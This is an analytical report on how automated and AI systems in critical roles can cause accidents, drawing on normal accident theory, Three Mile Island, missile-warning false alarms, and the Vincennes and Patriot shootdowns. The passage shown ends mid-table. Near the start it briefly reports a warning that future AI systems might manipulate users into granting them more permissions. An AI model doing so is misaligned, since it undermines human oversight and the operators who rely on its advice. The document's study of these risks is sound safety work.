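The plant's engineers should also check whether the aid needs each of its affordances, such as a network connection, then consider every action that the connection would make possible. An aid that only gives advice needs to read the sensors but not to send commands. If engineers connect it to the valve controller anyway, perhaps to save work on a later upgrade, the aid may be able to control the cooling valves as well as the feed.

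Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege to permissions, granting only what the task requires, and recommend weighing the benefits of wider permissions against the risks of less human oversight. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access or permissions. Manipulation may not be necessary, because after a year of good advice a busy manager could easily decide that the approval step was a waste of time.

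These limits work best against errors that the system would carry out itself. Permissions largely determine a system's nominal authority, but an aid without them can still affect the reactor through an operator who approves everything. A plant could follow least privilege fully while its operators went from reviewing 20 recommendations a shift to 400. An assessment of authority therefore needs figures from the control room, such as the number of recommendations per operator, the time spent on each and the share of planted errors that operators catch.

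### Whether advice is safe because a person decides

The experiments are strong evidence that advisory tools are not generally safe just because a human makes the decision, though people often defend them on that ground. Skitka's students were free to ignore the aid and had accurate gauges in front of them, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further, arguing that the real risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on it, not from the technology itself. That seems too strong, since a system at level 10 can do harm without anyone relying on its advice, but it is a fair warning about the lower levels.

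However, good advice also catches human errors. In the same experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and made about six more mistakes on the 12 where it failed. Air-defence crews have both followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice, with disastrous results. Horowitz and Kahn write that faulty automated identification contributed to fatal Patriot missile accidents in 2003, and Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

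Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do. In Skitka's experiment, the benefit of the aid would disappear if mistakes on the 12 events where it failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as the others. That could easily be true in a critical system, because trained models tend to do worst in situations that were rare in their training data, and the most dangerous conditions in a well-run plant are rare.

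Advice can reduce missed dangers even when people become less alert. Suppose an operator working alone misses 10% of dangerous conditions, and the aid fails to flag 5%. If the operator stayed just as alert with the aid, and their misses were independent, together they would miss only 0.5%. If the operator instead overlooked 41% of what the aid failed to flag, as the students did, together they would miss about 2%. That is about four times the ideal rate, but about a fifth of the rate for the operator alone.

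The harm from a false warning depends on whether there is a safe way to respond. If a plant operator believes a false alarm and shuts down the reactor, the plant loses a day's production, so an alarm aid that sometimes raises false alarms may be well worth having. An officer in a missile-warning centre has no equally harmless option, because believing a false warning or dismissing a real one could be catastrophic.

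## Why some systems turn small faults into large accidents

In most factories a stuck valve needs only a minor repair, but in 1979 one helped cause a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the damage from a fault depends largely on how the surrounding parts interact, and that in some systems these interactions make serious accidents inevitable. If he was right, we can't judge how much harm an AI system's errors could do from its position and authority alone.

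### Complexity and coupling

Perrow classified systems by two properties. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the late stage can disturb the earlier one. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle holds up the steps after it, and the cause is easy to see.

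Tight coupling means that parts affect one another quickly, with little slack in which to stop a failure. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can hold back the water once the wall breaks. In a university, which is loosely coupled, a dean can find a substitute for a sick lecturer or postpone the course. Perrow's chart combines the two properties, and the table gives some of his examples.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
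| --- | --- | --- |
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Charles Perrow argued in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Every part of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators, so designers add safeguards against the failures they expect. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody expected, defeating the safeguards and confusing the operators. In a tightly coupled system, the damage then spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called this a system accident, and considered it "normal" because it arises from the system's design, even if it is very rare. He thought accidents caused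 by a single component failing were far more common, and preventable.

Calling an accident "inevitable" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because even a plant with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each year would eventually have one if it ran forever. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises a similar reply to Perrow, that inevitability doesn't matter in practice if the expected wait is much longer than the system's life. The useful part of the theory is the claim that, with equally reliable parts, a complex and tightly coupled system should have these accidents more often than a simpler or slower one.

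### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, in a part of the plant that handles no nuclear material. Workers were clearing a clogged pipe in the equipment that purifies the plant's water. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that control the equipment's valves, and the valves closed. The main pumps then stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Within seconds the reactor shut down automatically, as its designers intended, but its fuel went on producing about 6% as much heat as before. Several things then went wrong together:

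1. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked both of their pipes. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights, and the crew took eight minutes to find the problem.
2. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.
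3. The crew had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level rose even as the reactor lost water, partly because steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water into the tank.
4. The crew concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency water supply, as their training had taught them to do.

The crew closed a backup valve 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. By then the top of the core was above the water, and more than half of the core melted.

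Perrow counts four failures, each of which the crew could easily have handled if it had occurred alone. Three of them had happened before. The fourth involved a new safety device, apparently the indicator light, which the plant had added after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier.

Few people would have listed the water-purifying equipment at Three Mile Island among the plant's critical positions, and an AI system running it would have seemed to pose little danger. But the fault could melt the core only because it could disrupt the reactor's cooling, which anyone would have listed. The accident therefore supports the idea that catastrophic risk depends on a few critical positions, though it also shows that a list of them should include whatever can disturb them.

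The Three Mile Island accident was not a catastrophe. About 2 million people nearby received an average radiation dose of around 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Perrow later concluded that catastrophes are hard to produce even in dangerous systems. The 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government afterwards counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but in each case some other condition was missing, such as a wind blowing towards a crowded neighbourhood.

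### Central control or local discretion

Perrow saw a dilemma in running such systems. Because they are tightly coupled, they need central control, since responses have to be immediate and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But because they are also complex, they need local discretion, since the operators closest to a strange combination of small faults are the most likely to understand it. Providing both is difficult, and perhaps impossible. At Three Mile Island, the crew followed a general rule against overfilling the system in a situation that its writers had not imagined. But letting every operator improvise is also dangerous, since one person's repair may undo another's.

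Adding safety devices can make matters worse. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's point about such devices but think he gave up too early, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or put slack back into it. They can even limit the harm from accidents they didn't foresee, as lifeboats do whatever the cause of a sinking.

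### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few disasters. Their evidence came mainly from two US aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, along with electricity grid management and firefighting teams. Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. The researchers found that these organisations prioritised safety, trained constantly, learned from small errors and kept backups. The organisations' answer to Perrow's dilemma was for leaders to set goals and build a shared culture centrally, then trust people on the spot to make the decisions the leaders would make.

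Dulac and colleagues argue that these organisations were never good counterexamples. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. La Porte and Paula Consolini said the organisations they studied had nearly full technical knowledge of their operations, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. By contrast, the space shuttle had over 3,000 waivers at any one time for a little over 4,000 of its most critical components. These waivers allowed it to fly despite unresolved problems.

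This criticism seems right, but it also gives a reason for optimism. According to Perrow himself, air traffic control was more tightly coupled until new separation rules and narrower routes loosened it. These structural changes made a dangerous system safer without grounding the planes.

In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, including false alarms. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. He also found that the organisations involved often failed to learn from accidents, partly because each had its own interests to protect. None of these events led to an accidental nuclear war, which a high-reliability theorist could count as a success, but that is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk were 1 in 100 a year, there would still be a 61% chance of getting through 50 years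 without such a war. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance would be 99.5%, which is less than twice as high.

Both theories may be right about different periods in an organisation's life. Williams and Yampolskiy describe one way to reconcile them, in which an organisation starts out careful and well trained, but years without an accident lead its staff to take shortcuts. The shortcuts do little harm until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again.

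### Measuring Perrow's terms

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins is more dismissive of normal accident theory. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that it covers only a tiny category of accidents, has ill-defined concepts and offers policymakers very little. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), he denies that even Perrow's main example fits the theory, and attributes the accident to management failures.

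He has good evidence for this. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier had described a very similar accident 13 months earlier, in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. The commission also called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", but only given poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, all of which the industry could improve. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster and did not act on them. Perrow concedes much of this, and doesn't count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the *Challenger* explosion as system accidents.

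Hopkins is probably right that the theory explains the origins of few disasters. Complexity and coupling could still affect how far an avoidable mistake spreads, which matters more for judging AI deployments. They can also be measured. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that did so for the petroleum industry and, by his account, supported the theory.

### What AI changes

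*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that AI can make a system both more complex and more tightly coupled. Because trained models are opaque, it may be unclear after a failure whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or something else. Operators may also fail to recognise a near miss because they don't know what one would look like. AI systems can also act faster than any supervisor can follow, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 flash crash.

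Controllers built in the 1970s and 1980s that kept adjusting their own model of the plant they ran show how a learning system can add hidden interactions. During long quiet periods, the data contained too little information to keep the model accurate, so its estimates slowly drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation provided new information, the estimates improved and the plant settled down. An operator would have seen months of calm, a burst of instability and a recovery, with no visible cause. A model that stops learning before deployment cannot drift in this way, though the plant around it can still change.

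AI could also make a complex system easier to understand. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Its displays showed the temperature and pressure, but did not show that at those values the cooling water was turning to steam. A simple calculation would have shown this, and a trained model might also have recognised the stuck valve from the pattern of readings. But a model that treated the indicator light as proof that the valve was closed would have repeated the crew's mistake, probably with a persuasive explanation. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a misleading diagnosis can be worse than a report saying only that something has failed.

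AI seems most likely to help when it interprets a system for people who have time to check its output, and most likely to hurt when it acts on the system faster than they can respond. Maas says many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. That is plausible for AI in combat or high-speed trading, but he supports the claim with argument and analogy rather than accident rates. He allows for exceptions such as sentencing algorithms, because courts act slowly enough for people to catch errors.

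Perrow's dilemma is hardest in situations that nobody foresaw, and trained models are least dependable in those situations. AI may therefore not resolve the dilemma, even though one system could watch the whole plant and still respond instantly to local details. Dietterich (2018) concludes in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation.

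### A short test for a proposed deployment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Four questions cover most of what such an account needs:

- How fast would the effects of an error spread?
- Could anyone reverse them?
- Is there a fallback that works without the AI?
- Could operators see the cause?

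They resemble the factors that Williams and Yampolskiy use to judge whether people could intervene in time. Speed matters only in comparison with how quickly people can respond, so it helps to calculate a margin:

margin = time until the harm is irreversible − (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act)

At Three Mile Island, the reactor core began to lose its cover of water about two hours after a valve stuck open. The crew took 2 hours and 22 minutes to close the backup valve, which was about 20 minutes too late to keep the core covered. They had noticed trouble within seconds, and the backup valve was quick to close and worked, so nearly all of the delay came from not knowing the cause.

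The first of two example AI systems, both in one chemical plant, comes from a fictional scenario in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021). A model reads the plant's sensors and indicates when it is safe to leave the exhaust vents open. It performs well for months. Then a windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the display still shows "safe". The operators leave the vents open during an unscheduled production run, and chlorine gas drifts towards the city centre.

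This deployment does badly on all four questions. Gas spreads within minutes, and nobody can recover it. The operators could close the vents by hand, but their only warning depends on the damaged sensors. If the gas would reach houses in 10 minutes, and the crew needed 5 minutes to notice, 15 to diagnose and 1 to act, they would close the vents 11 minutes too late. A separate chlorine detector that closed the vents automatically would remove the need for a diagnosis. But the engineers would have to check that closing the vents could not trap dangerous pressure inside the plant, the kind of interaction that worried Perrow.

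The other system chooses which safety valves to inspect each month. Its errors take months to matter, an inspector can visit a neglected valve at any time, and the plant can return to its old inspection calendar. It does well on these three questions but badly on the fourth, because a faulty valve that the model has wrongly skipped looks like a sound one. The risk assessor who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this a hidden failure, which stays invisible until an emergency. A systematic error could leave dozens of valves broken at once. A cheap remedy is to inspect some of the skipped valves at random. If 5% of them were faulty, checking 20 a month would have a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first month and about a 95% chance within three months.

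Such a test can show which deployments would be hardest to rescue, and often what to fix, but it would be much worse at predicting which of them will have a catastrophic accident. Hundreds of chemical plants have had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal for decades, so a test that correctly flagged all of them would still have been followed by only one such disaster.

The answers also depend on who gives them, and when. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a gas leak in 1985, then called it an accident waiting to happen. Even simple machines can surprise analysts. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner's movements could do at most about $200 of damage, then added a footnote about a similar robot that became tangled in a sleeping person's hair, and paramedics had to free the person. To find out whether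 the test predicts accidents, researchers would have to score many deployments in advance and follow all of them, including those that never have an accident. Perrow complains that investigators rarely look at plants that had the same faults but no accident.

A good score can also go out of date. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies an idea from research on the *Challenger* disaster to AI. The idea is that breaking a safety rule comes to seem normal once people have done it repeatedly without harm. The chemical plant, for example, might keep its chlorine detector but stop testing it. Regular drills with planted errors, run while the vents are safely shut, would show whether the margin has shrunk.

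## False alarms and mistaken engagements in missile warning and air defence

Perrow classed military early warning as a complex and tightly coupled system, and it was also one of the first uses of large computers. In the 1950s the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend North America against Soviet bombers. The first centre opened in 1958, and the network grew to more than 20.

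Radars sent their readings to the centres by telephone line. In each centre, a computer combined the readings into tracks and displayed them on screens. Operators picked out a track with a light gun and compared it with airline flight plans, and an officer decided whether to send up a fighter. The computer calculated an interception course and could transmit it to the fighter's autopilot. SAGE automated most of the gathering and analysis of information, and some of the action, but left the decision to the officer. The officer also had time to decide, because a bomber took hours to cross the Arctic and a pilot could fly out to check a doubtful track.

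Missiles took away most of that time. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official history of the Air Force's first missile-warning radars, gives an estimated flight time of 33 to 46 minutes from the Soviet Union. The radars were supposed to provide at least 15 minutes of warning. Nobody could go and look at a missile, so officers had to judge from their instruments. The software followed fixed rules, and according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), missile-warning software still does.

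By 1979 NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, used satellites to detect the heat of a rising missile and radars to detect the missile itself, so the same fault would probably not cause a false reading in both. Officers assessed a warning in up to three conference calls. A missile display conference involved the duty officers at the command posts, a threat assessment conference added senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counted 3,703 routine display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980 and another 147 about possible threats. Four warnings reached a threat assessment conference, and none had ever reached a missile attack conference.

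### Four false alarms

The Thule radar in Greenland had been in service for only a few days on 5 October 1960, when the moon rose in front of it. The radar projected two fans of radio waves, one above the other. The moon returned an echo from the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, from the upper one. NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest. The computer was also supposed to predict where missiles would land, but it made no predictions, so the staff treated the alarm as false. The Air Force had required a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but apparently nobody had considered the moon.

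Popular accounts are more dramatic than Ray's. A book quoted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* describes aircraft scrambling and crews fuelling missiles. Ray mentions neither, and the book calls the radar "White Alice", which was the name of a communications network in Alaska. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, but acknowledges that accounts differ over whether anyone panicked. An official history might well leave out a panic, but the book's mistake about the radar's name makes it weak evidence that one occurred.

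On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays, and the system automatically sent it to other command centres. In the White House memo *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then NORAD had launched fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

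Brown's timing may be too favourable. It is hard to reconcile with a record highlighted by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In that record, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Accounts of the bombers also conflict. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had increased their alert.

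Wright also gives the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the tape story a distortion, because the simulation was part of a software test and moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported that investigators had been unable to reproduce the fault after four months. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

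The most famous part of the story, a 3 a.m. call to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, may have happened on 3 June 1980 rather than during the November alarm. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House aide woke Brzezinski with news of 250 missiles, then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang again to say it was a false alarm. UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., but other histories put it at about 8:50 a.m. in Colorado. The call fits the June alarm much better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and one command centre's screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020.

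The June alarm came from a 46-cent chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Brown's account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives most of the timings:

- **Start:** Screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. The count soon jumped to 200.
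- **Under 2 minutes:** SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **6 minutes:** SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles.
- **12 minutes:** The Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.
- **32 minutes:** Officers ended the threat assessment conference. SAC stood down its crews a minute later.

Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts had rejected the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed any missiles, but NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else.

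The display had no formal authority over the bombers, but a warning on it could lead crews to start their engines, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of attack. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, but the call prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. A software fix failed to catch the error, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

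The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is the hardest to check, because the story depends heavily on interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer. By his account, a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The Russian government had neither acknowledged nor denied the event, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) reports that some Russians denied that any false alarms had occurred. Investigators eventually blamed the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight on cloud tops as launches, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

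Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, and called the decision partly a guess. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Russia Matters adds that ground radars showed nothing. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* points out that the radars would not have detected real missiles until minutes later, so their silence can't have helped much at first. His distrust of the satellites was reasonable. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concludes that the system could probably detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual missiles.

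Petrov had no power to launch anything, and the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Nobody has shown what his superiors would have done if he had told them the attack was real, so the common claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is unproven.

### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

Air-defence crews have less time to decide than missile-warning officers, and they can open fire themselves. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combined radar tracks and helped the crew identify them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US Navy, found from the ship's data tapes that the airliner had been climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had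 reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The error seems to have started with a military identification code, which an operator probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The crew already expected trouble because they were fighting Iranian gunboats, intelligence reports had warned of an attack, and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* a year earlier. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. Fogarty suggested that under stress the crew had fitted the data to the scenario they expected.

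The data in Aegis were largely correct but not easy to use. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, because the display did not show the trend. Still, the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the automated identification in the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. On 23 March a US battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both its crew, after Patriot classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, lacked a full communications link to their headquarters, and received no valid reply from the Tornado's identification equipment, which had probably failed. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18,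 killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that batteries had too little contact with the wider air-defence network. It also criticised the largely automatic way crews operated the system and the training that taught them to trust its software. The board wanted operators to have more control.

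In its main task, Patriot destroyed at least eight, and probably all nine, of the ballistic missiles it engaged. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, and some 60 batteries could each observe the same aircraft many times. The board noted that with millions of possible observations, even very rare errors could kill friendly crews. The Patriot shootdowns and the *Vincennes* disaster both show how people whose job is to catch a mistaken identification can miss it, though neither was a catastrophic accident.

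### What stopped the false alarms

| Case | Authority | Time | Independent evidence | Expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thule, 1960 | Could raise an alarm | At least 15 minutes of planned warning | No predicted impacts, though from the same system | New equipment, still undergoing tests |
| NORAD, 1979 | Could alert command posts | Dismissed in under 6 minutes, by Brown's account | Satellites and radars detected nothing | No crisis with Moscow |
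| NORAD, 1980 | Could alert command posts, and in practice start bomber engines | Doubted within minutes, over in about half an hour | Satellites and radars detected nothing | A false alarm seven months before |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Could alert Petrov and the general staff | Dismissed in under 5 minutes | Radars could not yet have helped | A real attack would be massive |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew could fire | Under 4 minutes | Another ship disagreed, but this did not change the decision | An Iranian attack |
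| Patriot (Tornado), 2003 | Crew could fire on the system's classification | About 1 minute | Poor link to headquarters, no valid identification signal | Enemy missiles |

People were present in every case, so human involvement doesn't explain the difference. The cases differ most clearly in what those people could check. NORAD's officers could compare the processed warning with data straight from the sensors, so they still had usable evidence when the central computer was faulty. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little besides the system's own classification. The *Vincennes* crew had better evidence on their screens but didn't use it, which suggests that a second source helps only if someone has the time and inclination to check it.

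The cases also differed in who had the authority to take an irreversible step. In the false alarms, officers first took steps they could reverse, such as starting engines, and a nuclear launch would have required further decisions by senior leaders. The captain of the *Vincennes* could order an irreversible act himself. Giving that decision to someone further away would not necessarily have been safer, because waiting is also dangerous for a ship that may be under attack, as the strike on the *Stark* had shown.

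Officers' expectation that a warning was false may have been the least dependable safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years in calm times, while a convincing false warning appears twice a year. A warning then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real, and an officer who doubts it will nearly always be right. Now suppose that in one month of a severe crisis, the chance of a real attack rises to 10%. A warning in that month has more than a one in three chance of being real, even though the computer is no more reliable. The officer would then need evidence from the sensors to justify doubting the warning, because an attack would no longer be unlikely enough to dismiss it on that basis alone.

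Petrov's reasoning has a similar weakness. He was right that five missiles made no sense as an all-out attack, but Soviet leaders also feared a smaller strike aimed at them. A fault that displayed hundreds of missiles would also have looked much more convincing to him.

These conclusions come from six cases, chosen partly because their outcomes differed. The comparison would be stronger if it included the many occasions on which air-defence crews correctly held fire.

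### Safeguards or luck

Brown, Hart and Goldwater thought the safeguards had worked. After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in the June 1980 false alarms the equipment had failed but people had evaluated its output correctly, and that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war.

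The senators could point to specific checks that had caught specific errors. Brzezinski (1980) forwarded Brown a fact sheet confirming that the sensors connected directly to the command centres had shown no hostile missiles throughout. But Brown said the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

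Others thought the outcome depended more on luck. GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified four years later that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan argued that the same alarms could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained at the time of complacency about false alerts.

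Such coincidences did not require extreme bad luck. On 3 October 1979, a radar indicated that a missile was heading for the sea off Oregon. William Odom, the aide who took the call, described the report as high-confidence in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The object was actually an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski it was "chilling" to wonder how to use the last four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in training, and one briefly seemed to threaten the United States.

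Such an event was unlikely to overlap with any one computer fault. If the 147 possible threats in 18 months were spread at random, the chance that a new one would begin during the 32 minutes of the June alarm was roughly 0.6%. An overlap would not by itself have led to war, but it would have removed the best reason for disbelieving the computer. A crisis could also make a possible threat and a computer fault more likely at the same time, since the two sides might move or test their forces while the warning centres changed their routines.

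The absence of a catastrophe can't settle the argument, partly because it is unclear how many tests the safeguards passed. If each of the four threat assessment conferences counts as one test, the record is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% per serious alarm, using the usual 95% limit. If all 147 possible threats count, the limit falls to about 2%. If the routine conferences count as well, it is below 0.1%. But most of the routine conferences were easy cases, so passing thousands of them is weak evidence that the safeguards would pass a hard one. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because if the safeguards had failed, few people might have survived to study them.

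A near miss is better judged by which safeguards it tested. In June 1980 the chip failed, the message software didn't catch it, and SAC crews started their engines in response to a false number, as their standing instructions required. The direct sensor data then stopped the error from going further. This is good evidence that independent sensors can expose a fault in the computers that process their data. It is much weaker evidence about a fault in the sensors, and almost no evidence about how a president would have responded, because the alarm never got that far.

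The safeguards reading seems better supported for the American alarms, at least for equipment faults in calm periods. Luck probably played a larger part in 1983, when the sensor itself was wrong and it was too early for radar to show the error. These records don't strongly support either reading for a false alarm during a crisis. The later changes were sensible under both readings. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before alerting the bombers.

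### Critical computers before widespread ones

At the time of the Thule false alarm in 1960, the United States had only a few thousand computers, and hardly any Americans had used one. Even in 1984, four years after the faulty chip, the Census Bureau found computers in only about 8% of American households. NORAD's missile-warning and space-tracking system had 84 computers in 1981, according to GAO. Surveys of computer use would not have shown that a handful of machines could send bomber crews running to their aircraft.

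The history of missile warning and air defence supports the premise that computers can be deployed in critical roles before they are widely adopted. People could not combine data from distant sensors quickly enough by hand, so the armed forces urgently needed to automate, and they could afford computers before these became cheap. But this doesn't show that these few deployments made a catastrophe more likely overall. Without computers, the United States might have had slower warning and been more tempted to keep bombers in the air or to strike first.

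The widespread use of a standard technology also affected NORAD. From 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force made NORAD use the military's standard command computers, which GAO found inadequate for real-time work. Programmers had to write more complicated software to compensate. GAO did not blame this policy for the false alarms, but the case shows how a technology chosen for general use can end up in a critical role it was not designed for.

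## AI in nuclear command and warning today

Nuclear-armed states are adding AI to their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but no public evidence shows that any of them lets AI decide whether to launch a weapon. Most of the documented tools detect objects, combine data or predict when equipment will fail. These tools have little formal authority, like the computers behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so the danger depends largely on how much officers and leaders rely on them.

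### From sensor to launch order

When sensors detect a possible launch, officers assess whether it is real, and planners and advisers prepare options. If the leader decides to retaliate, a communications network transmits the order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the two rules behind the US system: nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never be used without that order. AI could undermine either rule, for instance by missing a real attack or reporting one that isn't happening.

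The evidence on which countries use AI in which parts of nuclear command and warning is uneven. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Saalman (2026) found that the United States publishes the most on the subject, with China a distant second. Much of the other evidence comes from technical journals, news reports and industry sources.

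| Link | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | In use: rule-based software that detects launches | Inferred from secondary sources: AI in radars and early-warning platforms |
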